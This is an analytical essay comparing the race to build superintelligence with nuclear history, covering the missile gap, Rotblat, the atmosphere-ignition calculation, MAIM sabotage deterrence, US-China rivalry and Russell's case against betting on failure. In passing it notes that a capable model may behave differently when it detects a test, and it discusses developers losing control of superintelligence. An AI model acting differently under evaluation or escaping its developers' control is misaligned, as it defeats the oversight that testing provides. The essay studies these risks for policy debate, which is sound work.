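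The "missile gap" was a different kind of mistake, because the rival existed but was much weaker than it seemed. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence projected that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, US intelligence used spy satellite photographs to revise its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was already ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons for wanting them, so the earlier overestimate can't explain the whole build-up, but public support for a large one was much easier to win because of it.

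AI companies almost certainly know whether they have rivals, though they can misjudge the models a rival hasn't released. Governments are in a worse position to judge their rivals. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

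Governments can also underestimate a rival. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites reports that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. They had been able to follow China's chips and data centres, but DeepSeek had made much of its progress through better algorithms, which are easier to hide. After a surprise like this, a government may overestimate its rival the next time.

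### Why the work continued

By late 1944, Rotblat's reason for building a bomb no longer held. He left Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote in 1985, Rotblat tries to explain why the others stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. Many wanted to see whether the theory worked before they debated using the bomb. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide what to do with the results.

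These are Rotblat's recollections, forty years later, of colleagues he disagreed with. The project began out of fear of Germany, but by the time that fear had gone, other people had found other uses for a bomb. Rotblat recalls that as early as March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Japan was still fighting when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb in July and dropped two on Japanese cities in August.

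Secrecy also made it hard for Rotblat's colleagues to follow his example. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could explain publicly why he was leaving Anthropic, and his colleagues could reply in public.

In other respects AI development has more momentum than the bomb did. Developers can sell each AI model they build along the way, whereas an unfinished bomb was useless. The Manhattan Project had one customer, the US government, which could have ended it with a single order. AI companies have investors who expect a return and customers who depend on their products. A company with no rivals would probably slow down, but it would still have good commercial reasons to build a better model. Customers can also hold a company back by leaving if its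 products misbehave, a commercial pressure the Manhattan Project didn't face.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that it might set fire to the air. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet.

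To find out, the physicists compared how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast the air loses energy, mainly through radiation from its fast-moving electrons. Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating the next region. The reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. For example, they assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they come close enough to touch. Even then, the energy losses were always larger than the gains, according to the abstract of their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

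The margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, but no planned bomb could heat enough air to the temperatures where the margin was thin. The physicists estimated that this would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, while the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a very large volume of hot air, electrons would also pass energy to the escaping light, which would help stop the reaction.

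The calculation showed only that the bombs then under consideration could not start a fire that would spread through the atmosphere. The physicists still wanted more work on the subject, because their argument was complicated and few experiments supported it. Calculations like this can go wrong by leaving something out. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The calculation also did not cover the danger that has worried people ever since, that governments might use the weapons.

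In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have refused to go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this limit with the 10 to 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei has given of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Even the lower figure is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

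The two numbers measure different things. Compton's three in a million, reported many years later, was the most risk he would accept, not a calculation of the actual risk. Amodei's number is an estimate covering many kinds of catastrophe, not all of which would kill everyone. But if Buck's account is right, the comparison shows a large difference in how much risk people building a dangerous technology were willing to tolerate.

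Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The physicists knew which reactions could occur, could put an upper limit on each, and could compare gains and losses in the same units. There is no equation for calculating a model's chance of turning against its developers from its size and training data. Developers train a model and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. The percentages that Amodei and Evan Hubinger give are judgements, not calculations that a colleague could check for mistakes.

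The physicists who checked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere made worst-case assumptions and still found that it was safe. Worst-case assumptions about a superintelligence lead to the conclusion that it destroys everything, because nobody knows where to set the upper limit on the danger. Nitrogen also stays the same from year to year, whereas developers have to assess the danger again for each new AI model. This doesn't prove that the danger from AI is large, but it means that developers can't rule it out the way the physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere. People who cite that episode to show that scientists' worst fears come to nothing leave out that it took a worst-case calculation to dispel the fear.

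### How long a lead lasts

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own, which it had built with help from spies at Los Alamos. American leaders could not turn their monopoly into lasting control over the Soviet Union, even though the bomb had given them a clear advantage.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that in arms races, weapons usually spread quickly to any country able to make them, and that AI should spread faster still because digital technology is easier to copy. On this view, the United States and China face an open-ended competition in which being briefly ahead brings only small rewards. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon, won by the country that puts AI to use most widely. A country that believed this would worry less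 about having the best model and more about whether its hospitals and factories could use a good one.

Current evidence mostly supports this, since China's best open-weight models are only months behind. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a model is a set of files that China could probably steal if it wanted to.

The main argument against the comparison is that AI could improve itself recursively. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country with fully automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A lead in nuclear weapons didn't grow this way, because nuclear weapons can't be used to design better ones. The four-year US nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what will happen if AI research accelerates that much. If it doesn't, the record of earlier weapons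 is a better guide.

Even then, the leader would have to turn better AI into military power. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave the enemy unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if superintelligent AI directed them. But the fear that its missiles are about to become useless is enough to tempt a government to fire them early in a crisis.

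An AI race also lacks an agreed finish, whereas a weapons programme can test whether its bomb explodes. The Commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people across all mental work, but adds that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", a far higher standard. Officials running a programme with that goal could disagree for years about whether they had reached it, and each side could always find a reason to continue.

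The largest difference is that the first country to build superintelligence might be unable to control it, and its head start would then be of no use. A nuclear bomb can explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but it has no aims of its own, and the weapon the US government had in 1945 did what it was built to do. The bomb's history is no guide to how likely a country is to lose control of superintelligence, because the bomb never posed that problem.

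### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. They say its supporters assume that rivals would do nothing while one country gained permanent dominance or put everyone's lives at risk. They think a state that expected either outcome would try to stop the project.

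Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw on the later part of nuclear history, the period of mutual assured destruction, when neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The sabotage could escalate from secretly spoiling a training run to open cyberattacks, and finally to bombing data centres or threatening other targets. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain by racing. They also call for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and for strengthening America's AI industry.

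Tan contrasts the AGI race, in which making the disaster worse deters nobody, with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits stays safe as long as its rival also waits. With the payoffs from the earlier example (a cost of 10, a disaster worth −100 and an even chance of success), a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 120. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the prize must be above 1,020. In the AGI race, the threshold is 20 in both cases.

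A threat of sabotage works differently, because it reduces the chance of winning anything. Tan doesn't include it, but it can be added to his example. With a prize of 60 and an even chance that the AI is aligned, being first brings an expected gain of 30 for a cost of 10. If both sides expect sabotage to stop two thirds of projects after the money has been spent, the expected gain falls to 10, which equals the cost, and being first no longer has an advantage. Sabotage has to be more reliable to deter a country that expects a larger prize. If the prize is 600, it has to succeed about 97 percent of the time to have the same effect.

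*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence, makes roughly that objection. A developer whose training run has been sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

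Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. Today's largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and a determined state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Delay has some value because it gives safety research more time, but teams under attack would have strong reasons to hide their work and might use the time to catch up on lost progress instead of making their models safer.

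Another problem is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a line would work, because AI develops in small steps and a rival could cross the line without taking any single step that seemed to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a line so close to superintelligence leaves very little time to react. States are also supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

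According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence in most projections, and deterrence can work without exact lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. This example is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research could begin without any visible change outside the data centre. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern, and such help may become full automation too gradually for anyone to say which day it happened.

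Poor information could also cause the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that a government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. If each side thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI may become very good at finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems. If that makes cyberattacks and covert sabotage too difficult, only the threat of missile strikes will be left.

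Wildeford and Delaney think China might not dare to carry out even the milder threats, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also note that bombing a data centre would not be a normal response to training AI, which is currently an ordinary business activity. For the threats to be believable, governments would first have to treat a large training run almost as an act of war.

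Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their proposal. They argue that states that feared for their survival would consider sabotage anyway, and that discussing the limits beforehand would make this safer. They also reject comparisons with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would be responsible.

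This is a good answer to critics who treat MAIM as a copy of nuclear deterrence. It is less convincing about the risk of war, because it assumes that states would consider attacking even without MAIM. If governments don't yet see a rival's AI as a threat to their survival, a policy that encourages them to see it that way could create some of the danger it is meant to manage.

Other proposals keep the idea of stability but change what states threaten or protect. MIRI wants the line drawn much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in one place, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),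 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War but want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive an attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal for states to threaten retaliation against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure.

MAIM and the rideout strategy would have governments treat data centres in opposite ways. Under MAIM, data centres should stay vulnerable enough for a rival to disable them, and a country that fortifies its own may seem to be preparing to race, whereas under the rideout strategy, fortifying them keeps the peace. A government would also want strong protection to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want too. A rival might find it hard to tell which of these reasons a government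 had for fortifying its data centres.

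## The argument for staying ahead of rivals

A government that doubts whether threats or treaties can hold a rival back may decide that the safest course is to stay ahead of it. Many people who hold this view accept that advanced AI could end in disaster, and want their own side to build it first for that very reason. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

- Rivals will not stop, whatever we do.
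- A rival's success would be worse than ours.
- We can spend a lead on safety when it matters most.
- Our own chance of keeping control of the AI is good enough.

The argument for staying ahead depends on four assumptions. If rivals would stop, both sides could slow down together. If their success would be no worse than ours, there would be little reason to beat them to it. A lead improves safety only if the developer uses the extra time to make its AI safer, and winning the race doesn't help a developer that loses control of its AI.

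Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by about 2028. He argued that the government would have to beat the authoritarian powers to gain the "breathing room" to get through the dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote another passage, where he wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by doing extra work on alignment.

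US officials have mostly argued that China won't stop and that its victory would be terrible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Five days later, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that the warnings about AI were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)).

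Companies also make this argument, saying that careful developers should lead. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Elon Musk's version does not include the claim to be more careful. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as deciding that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and says he would rather take part than watch.

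### What China is doing and saying

Chinese companies are trying to catch up. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies train their models on the outputs of other companies' models.

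But a company can want a good, cheap model without wanting to be first to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has that second aim. They see less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign of the aim in China's public statements and actions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

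This is decent evidence about the present, but it can't rule out a secret programme, and China could change its mind once superintelligence seemed close. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips and now lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

China's response to Amodei's essay shows how hard it is to tell what the country would do if the United States slowed down. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China on the pace of AI, but also for continued limits on the chips it can buy, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should work together on AI and that fearmongering served no one's interest, according to the Los Angeles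 Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

A government that intended to race could easily call for cooperation, but one that sincerely wanted an agreement would also object to terms that kept it in second place. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of its Ministry of State Security wants to speed up work on a system for managing AI's security risks. Two days after Guo's remarks, Axios reported that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. His earlier claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction about how China would respond to an American slowdown, which hasn't happened.

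Even if China stopped, others might not. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Very few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, though, so the survey supports monitoring them more than racing.

### When expecting a race helps to start one

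Critics think that predicting an AI race can cause one, just as expecting a bank to fail can make it fail. Customers withdraw their money because they fear that others will do the same, and even a sound bank can run out of cash. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could discourage careful discussion of AI and set off a real race.

Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was a description of what would happen, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his 2024 essays, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they treated them as problems of national defence.

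Some of the people spreading the story also gain from it. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and cite Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' 2026 study of technology companies as power brokers in the contest between the two countries. *Making Sense of the Death Race* adds that people at AI companies now mention China when asked why they are building something so dangerous, but gave other reasons when OpenAI began. It also says that anyone who sincerely thought both outcomes were horrible would at least suggest a treaty.

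These points are a reason to check the companies' claims about China, but they don't refute them, since the companies could be right even if they are self-interested and gave this reason late. Amodei does now ask for coordination with China. The comparison with a bank run is also limited, because Chinese companies will compete for customers whatever anyone in Washington says. A change of language could therefore prevent some of the rivalry between governments, but not the commercial competition.

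### How bad it would be if China won

"It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told a House committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The best reason to think so is Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. A dictator with obedient AI would need far fewer of them. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, consider this a reasonable fear.

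Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a conflict, and a lead in AI would not automatically give China the advantage in all of them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly doubt that winning the race would let one country dominate the rest completely, partly because spies could copy whatever gave it the advantage.

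An American monopoly would also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner worries that chief executives of companies might be able to overthrow the US government if they controlled superintelligence. He would therefore give control to the government, which he trusts because of its courts, its constitution and its generals' willingness to refuse illegal orders. But that willingness protects people only as long as the government still needs generals.

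Bauschard's best question is why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. An AI that could give anyone control of the world would probably be much harder to control than a weaker one. So the more someone fears a Chinese victory because of what superintelligence could do, the more they should doubt that an American victory would leave Americans in charge. China's intentions would also matter only if China kept control of its AI. If it didn't, the result could be as bad for everyone as if an American company had lost control.

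### Whether anyone would spend a lead

How much a lead can improve safety depends first on its size. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind, and estimates the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models' answers, published research and methods that others have already paid to test.

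For this reason, an American slowdown might shrink the lead less than people expect. If US companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it. A limit on computing power might also shrink the lead less than expected, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that halves its computing power falls behind by less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

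China is also short of chips, as ChinaTalk notes, which gives the United States some more leeway. Bessent told the House committee that the United States has a substantial lead in advanced AI chips and that keeping them from others is very important, Yeni Şafak reported. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually, which would end this advantage. Theft could end it much sooner. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an American model, and a company whose model has been stolen has no lead left to use.

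Even if the lead is real and secure, somebody still has to decide that it is large enough. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that they should therefore keep the lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models consistently test months behind, but Americans keep describing China as about to catch up. Qian thinks this is because they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If she is right, a larger lead won't make anyone comfortable, and the need to get ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down yet.

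The nearest rival is usually American. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. But neither company can use the country's lead over China by itself. If Anthropic were one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and it slowed down alone, OpenAI would overtake it after a month. If both slowed down together, they would have six months before the Chinese developer caught up with OpenAI. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Western companies would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead".

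The companies have each used a little of their lead to slow down alone, as with OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay in November. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. A company is free to slow down by itself, as Sacks says, but Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. If the government wanted the lead to be used for safety, it would have to help the companies slow down together. The accord they signed with the White House that month doesn't limit their speed.

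Aschenbrenner also described how hard it would be for even a government in full control to decide whether to slow down. In his example, tests of a new superintelligence give ambiguous results, and officials are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when they learn that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He admitted he wasn't confident that the government would handle this well, but he thought private companies would handle it worse.

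### What racing adds to the danger

Rendall and colleagues accept that a country could lose the race by being too slow, but point out that it could also lose after racing as hard as it can. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Racing could also provoke China into trying harder, which would offset part of the advantage the extra speed was meant to bring.

A race could also lead to war, because it would put AI into weapons sooner and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that thought it was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's partly automatic "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI would add to a dispute that could already turn violent. Rendall and colleagues see some reason to doubt that a country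 would attack a rival over AI, since its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and Aschenbrenner's plan needs China to stay calm at that point.

Their greatest concern is that people will lose control of the AI. A race takes time and money from alignment research. It also encourages secrecy, so scientists in different countries can't easily compare results or warn each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that racing wasn't in any country's interest, because it added to these dangers while cooperation could deliver most of the same benefits.

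The physicist Max Tegmark made a harsher version of this case in 2024. He was answering a proposal, which Amodei then supported, for an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that joined. Tegmark called this a delusion and the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because in his view people were much closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling it. He argued that a company with such a plan would gain by sharing it, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to keep control of its AI.

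Tegmark wanted each country to permit AI that its developers could show to be controllable and forbid the rest, much as regulators do with medicines. He thought countries would do this out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. But a controllable AI could help somebody build an uncontrollable one, so the rules would also have to cover very capable assistants. The contest is a suicide race only if the winner is almost certain to lose control. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. At those odds, racing is a gamble that someone who feared permanent dictatorship more than disaster might take.

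Amodei himself no longer thinks the odds are good enough if development continues at full speed. He wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two for alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Trump can be content with the odds because he thinks the danger is exaggerated. Sacks supported the companies' right to slow down but acknowledged that he doesn't see what they see in their labs.

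A further difficulty with the companies' claim that careful developers should be at the front is that an extra competitor may make everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two careless companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 30 percent chance of losing control. A careful company joins, with a 10 percent chance of losing control and the same chance of winning as each of the others. The overall risk falls from 30 to 23 percent. But if the added competition makes all three hurry and raises each company's risk by 10 percentage points, the overall risk becomes 33 percent. In this example, the careful company reduces the overall risk only if its entry adds less than about 7 points to each company's risk, including its own.

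A leader can fund safety research without relying on its rivals' restraint. Rendall and colleagues note that no country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its solutions. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country that did the same with alignment methods would benefit somewhat from its lead even if a rival later overtook it.

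### When racing is the better bet

Whether to race depends on the chance of losing control and on how bad a rival's victory would be. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the United States values building superintelligence first and keeping control of it at 100, and values any loss of control, by itself or by China, at 0. If it races, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. If it holds back while China carries on, that chance drops to 40 percent, but the winner is half as likely to lose control, because developers are less rushed and have more safety research to use.

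Take a Chinese victory, with China in control of its AI, to be worth 50. If a race brings a 10 percent chance of losing control, racing is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50), or 81. Holding back is worth 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50), or about 67, so racing is better. The table gives the value of racing, then of holding back, for other cases:

| Value of a Chinese victory | 10% chance of losing control in a race | 25% chance | 50% chance | Racing is better below |
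|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 or 38 | 60 or 35 | 40 or 30 | 67% |
| 50 | 81 or 67 | 68 or 61 | 45 or 53 | 36% |
| 90 | 88 or 89 | 74 or 82 | 49 or 71 | 8% |

Two people who agree that a race brings a 25 percent chance of losing control can still disagree about racing if they value a Chinese victory differently. Someone who values it at 50 should race, while someone who values it at 90 should hold back. Someone who thought Chinese rule would be worse than losing control, and valued it at −50, would race unless the chance of losing control reached 92 percent. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might reason this way about AI.

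The answer also depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the danger and the United States' chance of finishing first. If ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down without losing much ground, that chance might fall only to 70 percent. In the middle row, racing would then be better only if the chance of losing control was below about 11 percent, instead of 36 percent. But if an American slowdown removed only a quarter of the danger, because most of it came from China's continued haste, racing would be better up to a 53 percent chance of losing control. If China slowed down too, so that the danger halved and the United States kept its 80 percent chance of finishing first, slowing down would be better in every row of the table.

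## Relying on advanced AI never being built

The arguments for and against racing both depend on somebody being able to build superintelligence. If nobody can, no country or company can win the race or lose control of the result. People who expect progress to stall may be right, but a safety plan that relies on this won't protect anyone if they are wrong.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued against this kind of confidence since at least 2014. That year the website Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. Russell (2014) replied in *Of myths and moonshine* with a story from the history of physics.

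On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester about turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report on the talk, relayed his warning to anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". Leo Szilard, who later helped to warn President Roosevelt about a German bomb, read about the talk in a London newspaper and thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nucleus) split an atom, and the atom released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, and so on. The historian Richard Rhodes dates this idea to 12 September, the day after the talk. Russell concluded that an expert may call something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible.

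Making the idea work took years. At first, Szilard suspected that beryllium would sustain the reaction, partly because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He saw uranium release the neutrons he needed only in March 1939. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's talk.

Rutherford was also less foolish than the story suggests. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from an accelerator, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people would release it before they had learned to live in peace. He was right about the accelerator method, but he was wrong to add that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful, which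 was a prediction about methods nobody had thought of yet.

One famous mistake doesn't show how often experts are wrong. People remember Rutherford and forget everyone who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. But perpetual motion violates a known law of physics, and no known law rules out machines more capable than people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell writes that people cannot insure against a catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity". He was responding to a report by AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He found this as odd as cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and he asks what evidence could even show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

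Russell used another analogy in a New York Times article that October, which The Lowdown Blog reprinted. A bus driver with all of humanity on board speeds towards a cliff and tells his passengers, "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there!" Even if the driver was probably right, the passengers could reasonably object that he has no plan for being wrong. AI companies are also investing in further progress, as if the driver were buying more fuel on the way. However, the analogy assumes that advanced AI would lead to catastrophe, and many sceptics doubt that more than they doubt that it can be built.

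### What the argument assumes

Russell's argument depends on three claims: developers are trying to build AI far more capable than people, they have a real chance of succeeding, and their success could be catastrophic if nobody has solved alignment by then. If all three are true, a plan that works only if developers fail gives people no protection in the case where they need it most.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers are trying to build advanced AI. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) put the value of artificial general intelligence at 15 quadrillion dollars or more. A trillion-dollar data centre would cost less than a hundredth of one percent of that. He expects the financial incentive to grow as the goal gets closer, which would make it harder to stop or change direction. The figure holds only if the AI works and somebody can collect the gains. Spending also doesn't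 guarantee success, as centuries of failed attempts to turn lead into gold show.

The spending makes it awkward for a company to tell investors that the goal is near while telling the public that it is too far away to worry about. Preparing for the goal is urgent if it is near, and investors may never get what they are paying for if it is far away. A company can consistently say that profitable AI is near and superintelligence is not. That position is reasonable for a company that sells useful products today, but harder to defend for one whose business plan depends on AI that improves itself.

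In 2026 the leading developers mostly give investors and the public the same message. Anthropic's share filing listed 93 pages of risks, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned publicly that AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. Mixed messages are now easier to find among politicians such as President Trump, who dismisses the warnings about AI but expects it to decide which country wins. He could be right about both, but anyone relying on that should explain why AI that powerful would be easy to control.

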